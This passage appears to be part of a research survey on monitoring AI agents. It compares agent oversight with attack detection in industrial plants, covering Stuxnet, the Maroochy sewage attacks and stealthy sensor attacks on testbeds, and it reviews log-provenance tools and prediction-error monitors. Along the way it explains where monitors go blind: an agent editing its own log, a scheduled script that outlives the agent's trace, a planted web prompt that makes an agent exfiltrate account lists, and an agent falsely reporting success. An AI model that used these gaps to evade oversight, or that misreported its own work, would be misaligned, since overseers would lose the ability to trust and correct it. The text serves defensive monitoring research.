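Another way to check a log is to test it against separate rules. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the rules in temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". For example, G(edit → F test) requires a test at some point after every edit, and G(¬delete) forbids deletion. Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the compliance score of a run is

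C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A monitor can enforce the two example rules at different times. A proposed delete breaks the second rule whatever happens next, so the harness can refuse it. An untested edit doesn't break the first rule until the run ends, because the agent might still run the test. Monitors can therefore catch forbidden steps before they happen, but they can detect missing steps only when the run ends, unless the rule sets a deadline.

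Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists, requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so a model couldn't guess the procedure from their names. A program worked out the correct sequence for each task and derived the rules from it. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In "block-and-warn", the harness refused a call that broke a rule but let it through if the model immediately repeated it. In "soft-block", the harness ended the run after repeated violations.

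| Model | Order checks passed | Correct answers | Compliance, no intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 51% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 33% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
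| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The first two columns of figures are for runs without intervention. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls, so someone who looked only at its answers would miss nearly all of these deviations. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many order violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure called for one at a time. Such shortcuts may be harmless in arithmetic, and a monitor that flagged every order violation would raise an alarm in most runs.

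Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, while soft-block reduced it for three. Ending a run prevents the model from correcting its mistake, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway through a real transaction could do damage.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that combined the score, answer correctness and closeness to the correct sequence. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The reward came from the log, so the model couldn't earn it just by describing its work differently. But a developer who trains on these rules should reserve other rules for monitoring.

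### Tasks with no fixed procedure

In AgentLTL's benchmark, a program can supply the correct sequence for every task, but in real work nobody can write down in advance which files an agent should read to fix an unfamiliar bug. Rehse and colleagues list the dependence on process models, which may not exist, among the reasons why few companies use conformance checking. This objection is stronger for agents with open-ended tasks, and I think it rules out full alignment for them, because most of the "extra" steps would be ordinary exploration.

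However, a monitor doesn't need the full sequence if it has a list of steps that must or must not occur. Anderson and Reza (2026), in *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, tested this on a small web service. Their specification listed three required steps and two forbidden ones, and the checker ignored everything else in the logs. They planted three kinds of deviation and sent 100,000 requests. The checker marked 18,912 requests as non-conformant and identified which entry each had violated. The test shows that partial specifications work, but because the service was simple and they knew what they had planted, it doesn't show how hard such specifications are to write for an agent.

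Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) offer better evidence on that point in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. They used a language model to turn written company policies into temporal rules, which people then reviewed. In simulated customer service, an agent without the policies correctly avoided 32% of forbidden tasks and completed 91% of permitted ones. When the rules were enforced at each tool call, it avoided 98% of forbidden tasks and completed 90% of permitted ones. When the policies were put in the prompt instead, it avoided 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones.

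The rules did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues checked whether misread log entries explained the misses, and found that correcting the most important one raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The rules missed the remaining quarter because none of them covered what the agent had done.

Written policies also contain rules whose violation hardly justifies an alarm. On another customer-service benchmark, in 97–99% of the runs where Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome, it broke a policy rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn.

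Another option is to learn the procedure from past runs. *TraceCompiler* (2026) turns recorded agent traces into mostly deterministic workflows. Like Dubey's predictor, these workflows reflect what agents usually do, so if agents usually change both servers' configuration files, the learned workflow will include the second edit.

Prohibitions are therefore the easiest part of the theory to apply to open-ended work. A rule against editing the production server's file doesn't require a model of how to fix a timeout, and a harness can enforce it by blocking the edit. But the user in that example never wrote such a rule, so someone has to derive it from the request.

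## Evidence from industrial plants and testbeds

Real pumps leak, stick and age, so they never match a model exactly. Engineers therefore have to test a monitor on the equipment itself. Researchers usually do this on testbeds, small working plants that they are free to attack.

### Timing valves and pumps

A motorised valve takes several seconds to open, and the water takes a little longer to reach full flow. Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, use the total time as a fingerprint of the valve and its pipe. They measure it with a downstream sensor because an attacker can fake the valve's own status message. The timing ends when the sensor's reading has covered 90% of its usual range.

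One study on SWaT, a working water-treatment testbed, compared the time devices took to switch with their average switching times. One inlet valve, for example, took an average of 17.8 seconds to open. A separate CUSUM test for each device and direction of switching tracked departures from the average. The thresholds were set on recorded data so that at most 2% of normal operations would be falsely flagged as too slow, and at most 2% as too fast.

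A script then attacked the live plant over ten hours of operation. The detector caught about 391 of 521 attacks, or 75%, counting alarms for operations that stopped partway or took too long.

| Attack | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a device on and off repeatedly | 105 | 100% |
| Freeze the sensor reading while a device switches | 62 | 97% |
| Fake both the device's status and the sensor's response | 117 | 89% |
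| Fake a smooth sensor response while a device switches | 53 | 83% |
| Put a device in manual mode and send it one command | 116 | 53% |
| Swap the readings of two sensors | 39 | 31% |
| Hold flow readings constant | 29 | 17% |

The last two attacks don't involve switching a device, so there is usually nothing to time. The 53% result is more relevant to AI agents, because in that attack a real device carries out a real command that the plant's controller did not send. Some of these commands had no effect because the device was already in the requested state. The fingerprint also tests only whether the device responded properly, and a healthy valve takes its normal time to open whether or not the command was legitimate.

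Ahmed and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the live runs. Attacks came roughly every 70 seconds, so some alarms may have coincided with an attack by chance.

One watermark against replay attacks delays commands by a random time instead of adding noise to them. Detection worked with delays above 35 seconds, but a 5-second delay was hard to tell from noise. A slow-filling tank can tolerate such delays. In the worst case considered, an inlet valve that failed to close would take almost seven minutes to overflow the tank.

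### Two detectors on the same heaters

Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, gave the attacker far more knowledge. Their plant was a desktop device with two small heaters, which a controller kept at 40 °C. The attacker knew the models of the plant, controller and detector, and could replace the thermometer readings. The attacker tried to heat the device as much as possible without triggering an alarm.

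They compared a chi-squared test, applied to each second's residual separately, with a detector that kept a running average, weighted 80% to the previous average and 20% to the latest residual. They tuned both to give one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, assuming Gaussian noise.

| Detector and controller | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Alarm during the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.8 °C | 18.1 °C | No |
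| Running average | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C | No |
| Running average, controller with integral action | 9.1 °C | 14.1 °C | Yes, repeatedly |
| Chi-squared, secret noise added inside the controller | 18.3 °C | 17.8 °C | Yes, almost at once |

The attacker could heat the device five times as much under the chi-squared test as under the running average, which accumulates small residuals as CUSUM does. In the two undetected attacks, the measured rise was within 1.5 °C of the prediction, even though the heaters were nonlinear and their noise was not exactly Gaussian. This is good evidence that engineers can calculate the limits of stealthy attacks on real equipment.

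The numbers would be worse in a working plant. Nobody would tolerate an alarm every 20 seconds, so the threshold would have to be higher, which would allow more heating under either detector. However, an operator looking at a graph of the detector's output would have noticed both of the attacks it missed, because the normally jagged line went flat at the threshold.

The attacker needed to know the controller's internal state, which was hard to estimate when the controller used integral action. Errors in the estimate triggered alarms while the attacker was still preparing the main attack. The heater still reached 54 °C because the experiment continued after the alarms. Umsonst and Sandberg also cite 2016 experiments by Urbina and colleagues on a water-treatment system. In those experiments, integral action made sensor attacks more harmful but helped against actuator attacks, much as it compensated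 for the weak pump.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. An industrial controller sets the speed of their motors through programmable power supplies called frequency converters. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack from the code and from photographs and video of the plant.

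The centrifuges normally spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet suspended the controller's own program and commanded 84,600 for 15 minutes. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, that speed would have taken the rotor wall to 443 metres a second, about the limit of what the aluminium could withstand. About a month later, Stuxnet slowed the centrifuges to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in total. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds and can break each time.

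The converters and motors carried out these commands correctly, so this was a setpoint deviation. Detecting it required comparing the true speed with the speed the plant's engineers had chosen.

Operators would have seen normal speeds on the monitoring software during the attack, but sources disagree about why. Langner explains that the software read speeds from the controller's memory, which the suspended program had stopped updating, so any display would have kept showing the values from before the attack. Symantec's 2011 analysis, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, instead describes Stuxnet recording normal frequencies and playing them back to the monitoring software. Langner considers this a common misconception and attributes the replay to an earlier attack on gas pressure, which repeated 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings.

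Inspecting the controller's program would not have helped much either. The *Dossier* found that Stuxnet returned clean copies when an engineer used the infected software to read the altered blocks of code.

Sound was an independent measurement of centrifuge speed. Langner argues that staff in the hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. A display connected directly to the converters should also have shown the change, since it would have bypassed the controller's memory.

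Broken centrifuges were a weaker clue because they were common. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. The plant had a separate protection system that isolated failing centrifuges so the others could keep running. Stuxnet left this system working during the speed attack, but the system's screens routinely showed isolated centrifuges, so a few more would not have stood out.

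People outside the plant discovered Stuxnet. Someone submitted a version of it to an online virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, came across a newer version that spread between Windows computers using previously unknown security flaws. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors saw at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

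### The Maroochy sewage attacks

In early 2000, the radio-controlled sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Vitek Boden was causing the faults. He had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. He drove around the area with a laptop, a radio and a stolen pumping-station computer, sending commands to the 142 stations. The attacks spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

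*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss) calls Boden the "ultimate insider" because he knew the system well. But he had no authority to use it when he attacked it, and Queensland Judgments (2002) records convictions on 26 counts of using a restricted computer without consent. His commands worked because they came from the contractor's own configuration software, and because a device identified itself only by a number the software could change.

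Abrams and Weiss found that the system had no cyber security defences, so the case doesn't show whether authentication would have stopped him. It might have, unless the stolen computer still held valid credentials. It would not have stopped him from sending the same commands a year earlier, when he was the site supervisor. An AI agent that oversteps is usually in the same position as he was then, because its tool calls carry credentials that its user gave it.

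The first sign of trouble was the number of faults, which had never exceeded three or four a day until it rose dramatically in late January, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). In Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, the operations coordinator recalls that staff initially suspected a neighbouring control system or badly implemented software. The contractor reinstalled the software, but the faults continued, and engineers had no log that could explain them.

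A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager then began recording all the radio traffic. The harmful messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but Yager inspected it and found it working properly. He changed its number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false. The intruder later switched to other numbers. On 23 April, police stopped Boden's car and found a pumping-station computer set to number 4, the number the intruder had used that evening. The laptop's start-up and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log.

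Attributing the messages took expert judgement even with the log. At the trial, Boden pointed to three identical messages sent on one day from different addresses, arguing that a malfunction or a council employee could have caused the messages blamed on him. Witnesses attributed two of the three to maintenance staff trying to repair the damage, so an attack and a repair could produce the same message text.

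### Conditions that made detection work

Testbeds measure how well a monitor catches deviations that researchers chose, in a process they have modelled. Their results are weak evidence about deviations outside the model, and the timing detector's results dropped sharply when an attack didn't switch any device. Testbeds also can't show how often real attacks go unnoticed, and neither can incident reviews, which include only known cases. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), for example, covers disclosed and documented incidents. A 2009 list of known industrial attacks would have omitted Stuxnet, which was still undiscovered.

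Physical laws helped where detection did work. Water that enters a tank must stay there or leave, so an unwanted pump command eventually changes a level or a flow. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) gives the example of a power grid, whose currents and voltages must obey Kirchhoff's circuit laws.

Agents mostly work with things that are not conserved. For example, an agent can copy a customer list to another server without changing the original. Money is an exception, because a payment that leaves one account should arrive in another, and an agent's use of paid services appears on a bill. Checking payments and bills is worthwhile, but it covers only a small part of what an agent can do.

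The plants also had a fixed purpose. The heaters had to stay at 40 °C, the centrifuges had to spin at one speed, and the valves opened and closed in the same way each time. Engineers could learn what was normal from past operation and treat a departure from it as a likely fault. A coding agent gets a new instruction for every task, so an action that was right in one task may be forbidden in the next. An agent that processes the same kind of invoice every night is closer to a plant because its earlier runs provide a baseline, but if it habitually oversteps its instructions, the baseline will include that behavior.

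Finally, detection needs a sensor that the faulty part cannot write to. Chamanbaz and colleagues exclude covert attacks by assuming that an attacker never alters commands and measurements at the same time. At Natanz, the same infected controller set the speeds and supplied the readings. At Maroochy, the intruder had no control over Yager's recordings, which came from the radio network itself.

People who deploy agents can meet this condition because they decide where to store the log and which credentials the agent receives. But a coding agent that runs under a developer's own account on a laptop can usually edit any log the developer can edit.

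## Recording what an agent did without relying on its word

If an agent can edit its own log, a planted instruction could make it delete the entry for an unwanted action. A monitor that compared the log with the user's instruction would then find nothing wrong, so it needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation, clicked in the agent's own chat window, for an email to a press address. The mail gateway's log shows that the email went out. But the authorisation server, which records the approvals the firm's policy requires, has no approval for it. Someone with only the agent's log would have concluded that the email was properly approved.

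### Four sources of evidence

The table ranks the sources by how well they establish that a change really happened, from weakest to strongest.

| Source | Who or what produces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model | Anything the model omits or invents |
| Framework log of tool calls | The harness | What a script did after it started |
| Operating-system events | The kernel | The reason for an event, and anything on other machines |
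| Changed state | The files or service | Reads, and changes that the agent reversed before the check |

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) show how an agent's self-report can be wrong without any intent to deceive. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to organise research files into a shared hub on a replica of the file service Box. Without documentation, the model tried the wrong part of the service, got empty responses, and reported success even though the service had no new hub.

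A framework log would have shown those empty responses, but it has its own weaknesses. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) notes that some agents read and write files through shell commands, so counting file operations by tool name misses theirs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a transcript shows the same payment twice, the payment tool may have run twice, or one execution may have left two records. Framework logs can also be open to tampering. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Ring-0 by Default* that an agent's transcript usually sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify.

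Operating-system events come from outside the framework. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates an agent's reports from the machine's records, because a logged shell command doesn't prove that the program ran. Conversely, a program's network connection doesn't show which of the agent's requests caused it. The sources lower in the table are better evidence of what happened, but they contain less information about why.

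### How AgentSight links requests to events

AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues run outside the agent framework, tries to supply the reason as well. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. AgentSight then works in four steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic. It copies prompts before encryption and the model's responses after decryption, which requires no change to the agent.
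2. Another tracks new processes and builds a family tree that starts with the agent. It passes on file openings, network connections and program launches only if they come from the agent or its descendants.
3. A correlation engine links these events to the model's responses. It uses the family tree, a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each response, and matching text, such as a filename that appears in both.
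4. A second language model reads the linked trace and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each job three times with the AgentSight monitor and three times without it. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling.

AgentSight was also tested on an attack. An agent had to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This comparison of command and executed action is possible because the captured traffic includes the instruction.

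In another test, AgentSight detected a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. It also recorded a team of six coding agents that delayed one another by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't establish its detection or false-alarm rates.

### A script that runs later

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a nightly clean-up of the test server's old log files. At 3 p.m. the agent writes a script that also deletes old logs from the production folder, and adds it to the machine's scheduler. The scheduler runs the script at 3 a.m.

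| Source | 3 p.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "Set up a nightly clean-up of the test logs" | Nothing, because the agent has finished |
| Framework log | One call writes the script, another schedules it | Nothing |
| Operating-system events | The agent's process writes two files | The scheduler starts a shell, which deletes files from both folders |
| Changed state | A new script and a new schedule entry | Log files missing from both folders |

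Someone who reads the script in the afternoon can stop the deletion. A snapshot taken then shows the script before it has done any damage. A snapshot taken the next morning shows the damage but not what caused it.

AgentSight loses the connection too. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so its events never enter the trace, and twelve hours is far outside a half-second window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by labelling whatever the agent touches. When its eBPF program detects a new prompt in the decrypted traffic, it gives that exchange a number, which serves as the label. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. In the example, the 3 p.m. label passes from the agent to the script and then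 to the 3 a.m. shell, so the deletions appear under the user's request.

In one test of AgentLoupe, an agent wrote a scheduled script that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. AgentLoupe linked the later connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In a second test, an agent in one session added a malicious instruction to a file that agents read when they start. An agent in a later session followed the instruction after an ordinary user request, and AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file.

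Over five runs per task, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for exploring a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, they could all inherit the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a cross-reference to the old one.

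*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that labels can survive a handover through a file. In the test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two kinds of processor, and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. Every run used the same chain, so the results are evidence of reliability on one known path.

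Agent-Warden doesn't track network connections or some faster ways of reading and writing files, and its labels disappear when the machine restarts. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, so a restart at midnight would probably break the link between the 3 p.m. request and the 3 a.m. deletion.

### Where to put the sensors

Some monitors miss events even on their own machine. Wong and Chen's collector checks for running processes at intervals so that it can work on several operating systems. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it caught, in 18 of 30 runs, a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It never caught the process when it checked every half second. An eBPF program has no gap between checks because it runs whenever the event it is attached to occurs.

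A missed process can also lead to a false accusation. If several observed processes could match a command, ExecWeave makes no link. But if it misses the real process and records only one similar process, it can wrongly link the command to that process.

Other gaps depend on where the action takes place:

| Channel | What a monitor on the agent's machine records | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
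| Remote tool or service | The call and the connection | The remote service's log |
| Sub-agent that shares a process with its parent | The action, but not which agent took it | The framework's log, if it tags each call with an agent |
| Browser session | A browser exchanging data with a website | The website's account history |

An action that affects only unrecorded channels is undetectable, so recording what an agent does on a remote service requires a sensor at that service. A second kernel monitor on the same machine as the first would not help.

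### Snapshots before and after

When nobody can record the actions inside a service, comparing its state before and after a run can still reveal their effects. Pysklo and colleagues do this with working replicas of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the project tracker Linear. They copy the service's database tables at the start and end of each task, then match records by their unique keys. A key found only in the second copy means a record was added, a key found only in the first means one was deleted, and a key found in both with different contents means the agent modified the record.

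Each of the 224 tasks has a list of expected changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as automatic timestamps. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the task, even if the agent did everything the user asked. For example, an agent told to move one meeting fails if it also moves another. The agent can use any calls to make the expected changes.

The rule treats every unexplained change as unwanted. That works when someone has listed every expected change for a known task, but a user's one-line request doesn't come with such a list. The replicas also give the agent sole use of the service. On a company's live Slack, the comparison would include every message colleagues sent during the run, and someone would have to separate their changes from the agent's.

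Snapshots also can't show that an agent read a confidential file or sent a copy elsewhere, so the benchmark by Qu and colleagues combines snapshots with two separate records of the agent's actions.

### Signed logs and receipts

An intruder or a careless agent can still alter a good log after the event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) detects such changes with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the data does. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The recorder regularly publishes a hash of the latest entries on a public blockchain, where the agent's operator can't rewrite it. In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms.

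Checking a log's entries can't reveal an action that was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals, and they can't guarantee that entries made after an intruder takes over the machine are true. To find missing entries, Zhao and colleagues compare the agent's log with an independent one, kept by an email gateway, in both directions. An email in the gateway's log but not in the agent's is an omission, while one only in the agent's log may never have been sent. This requires every external email to pass through the gateway.

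In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model can't access. A checker then compares the model's claims with the receipts. On a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, the checker caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. This protects users from a mistaken model, but whoever controls the signing software could still forge the receipts.

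*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that an agent calls records the action. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log. The owner later uses the token to find the receipt, checks the signature, and decrypts the contents. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt.

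Sello produces no receipt when the agent acts without calling a participating service, such as when the agent edits a local file. A service could also collude with the agent's operator, and a log could return only some of the matching receipts. The most immediate problem is that no services had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote.

Regulation might create a reason to adopt something similar. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging, and the first of these duties applies from December 2027. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

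### Privacy, cost and volume

A monitor that copies decrypted traffic also collects private messages, source code and passwords. Wong and Chen warn that this material can still do harm even if it stays on the user's own machine. One way to limit the exposure is to encrypt each entry separately. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the others.

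Data can also be deleted without breaking a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions they record, so anyone can still verify that a decision took place. However, an investigator who learns of a problem after the erasure can no longer read the details.

The overhead of recording depends mostly on the method. The eBPF monitors added at most 8% in these tests, while Wong and Chen's portable collector added between 62% and 409%. The highest figure comes from a very short job, which went from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds. Protecting the record adds little overhead by comparison. Agent Flight Recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events costs $2.30. A Sello receipt takes 467 bytes and about half a millisecond of computing time, excluding network delay.

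Storing the events is therefore easier than reviewing them. The six coding agents that Zheng and colleagues monitored produced 3,153 events even after AgentSight merged related ones, and a person or program has to decide which ones to examine.

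## Experiments with prediction-error monitors on AI agents

A natural way to filter long logs is to predict each step of a run and show a reviewer only the steps with large prediction errors. Dubey built a monitor that does this. It learns from healthy runs what an agent's next step usually looks like, then adds up its prediction errors with CUSUM and raises an alarm when they pass a threshold. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) makes the general case for such alarms, arguing that people who run a language model should check whether its behaviour has changed, as well as whether each answer is good.

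### Predicting the next step

Dubey's software turns each step into a list of 43 numbers, x(t). Thirty-two encode the text, four summarise the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and seven describe the action's type, its duration, how much output it produced and whether it caused an error.

The predictor is an echo-state network, a network whose internal connections are random and stay that way. Its state h carries a fading memory of earlier steps:

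h(t) = (1 − α)h(t−1) + α tanh(Wh(t−1) + Vx(t))

x̂(t+1) = A[h(t); x(t); 1]

The matrices W and V are random, α sets how quickly the state changes, and the square brackets stack the state, the current step and a constant into one column. Only A is learned, by a least-squares fit to healthy runs. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

The surprise at each step is the largest squared error among the predicted numbers, each divided by its usual error σᵢ on healthy runs:

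q(t) = maxᵢ ((x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)) / σᵢ)²

The monitor averages q over several random networks and accumulates it:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(q(t)) − κ)

Here z is the standardized surprise, and κ has the same role as the 0.25 in the tank's CUSUM. The text, the token probabilities and the actions each have their own sum, because a shift in four numbers would barely change an average over 43. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest sum passes a threshold, which Dubey sets so that only a chosen share of healthy runs reach it.

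The tank's observer received the control signal, but Dubey's predictor has to predict the agent's choices as well as their results. A changed goal can therefore raise the residual if it makes the agent behave differently from the healthy runs. But only later versions use the user's instruction, through a feature that measures how closely each step resembles the task.

### What the monitor caught

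Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey writes in one passage that 770 of the runs used real tools and in another that all of them did. In most of the failed runs, the test software injected a fault at a known step. The table gives the range of detection rates across the datasets with live agents.

| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
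| Looping: the agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Cascade: one tool error leads to others | 17–100%, and at least 55% on seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt goal drift: the agent turns to another goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Garbled data in a tool's result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document in a tool's result | 0–20% |

The monitor was good at detecting failures that changed the agent's actions, but poor at detecting those that changed only the content the agent worked with. For example, an agent takes the same steps whether it summarises the right document or the wrong one. Dubey added nine features that compare tool results with the queries behind them, which raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%. The features made no difference when the corruption left the text of the results unchanged. No monitor that scored one step at a time detected slow goal drift, because each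 step looked much like the one before.

The accumulated sum also needs time to grow. Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a simpler detector that has no memory and measures only how unusual each step is. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, but only 9 points higher when it continued for three or fewer. An agent that makes an unwanted edit to a second configuration file may finish right after that single step, before the sum has had time to grow.

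### New models and natural failures

A common measure of such monitors is the AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs of one model, qwen2.5:7b, and applied it to another, llama3.1:8b, with matching tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy runs of llama3.1:8b raised the AUROC to 0.885.

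Anyone who deploys the monitor therefore has to collect new healthy runs after changing the model, and probably after changing the tools or settings too.

A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of the fault.

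Failures that arose without injected faults were even harder to detect. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. Eleven runs failed: seven stopped without an answer, three contained invented figures and one mixed up its sources. The monitor caught one of the three runs with invented figures. Its AUROC over all 30 runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failed runs tended to score lower than healthy ones. This may be because the runs that stopped without an answer gave the monitor little to add up. A five-line program that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven of those runs with no false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that results on injected faults may not carry over to other failures.

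Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a predictor on a model's activations, instead of its visible output, from about 80 successful runs and used it to find the faulty steps in failed runs. The AUROC was 0.629 on runs of the same kind, and 0.758 on a different collection after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two sets of activations. This suggests that activations may transfer better than Dubey's 43 numbers. However, every test run had failed, so the scores don't measure how well the method distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

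### Recomputing the answer

Dubey also tried checks that don't use prediction. In the test tasks, the agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received, and another tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required.

On the same runs, the check on totals caught 60% of failures and the monitor caught 54%. They differed more in false alarms. On 63 healthy runs, the checks raised none and the monitor raised 11 (17%). Adding the check for missing calls raised detection to 96%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs, with the checks unchanged, is a fairer test. On that set they caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the check for missing calls, and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs.

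Dubey also used the checks to repair failed runs. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and told it which check had failed. This fixed 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again from the same point. Also giving the agent the correct figures did not improve the result.

These checks work because someone has written down what a correct run must contain. They detect an agent that does less than it was commanded to do or reports a wrong total. Both would miss an agent that made every required call and added correctly but then emailed the result to the wrong department.

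### When deviations are rare

About half the runs in these comparisons had failed, but deviations may be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 1% of them deviate. At the rates Dubey measured, the monitor flags 54 of the 100 deviating runs and about 1,730 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only about 3% of the flagged runs are real deviations, so a reviewer has to check about 33 of them to find one.

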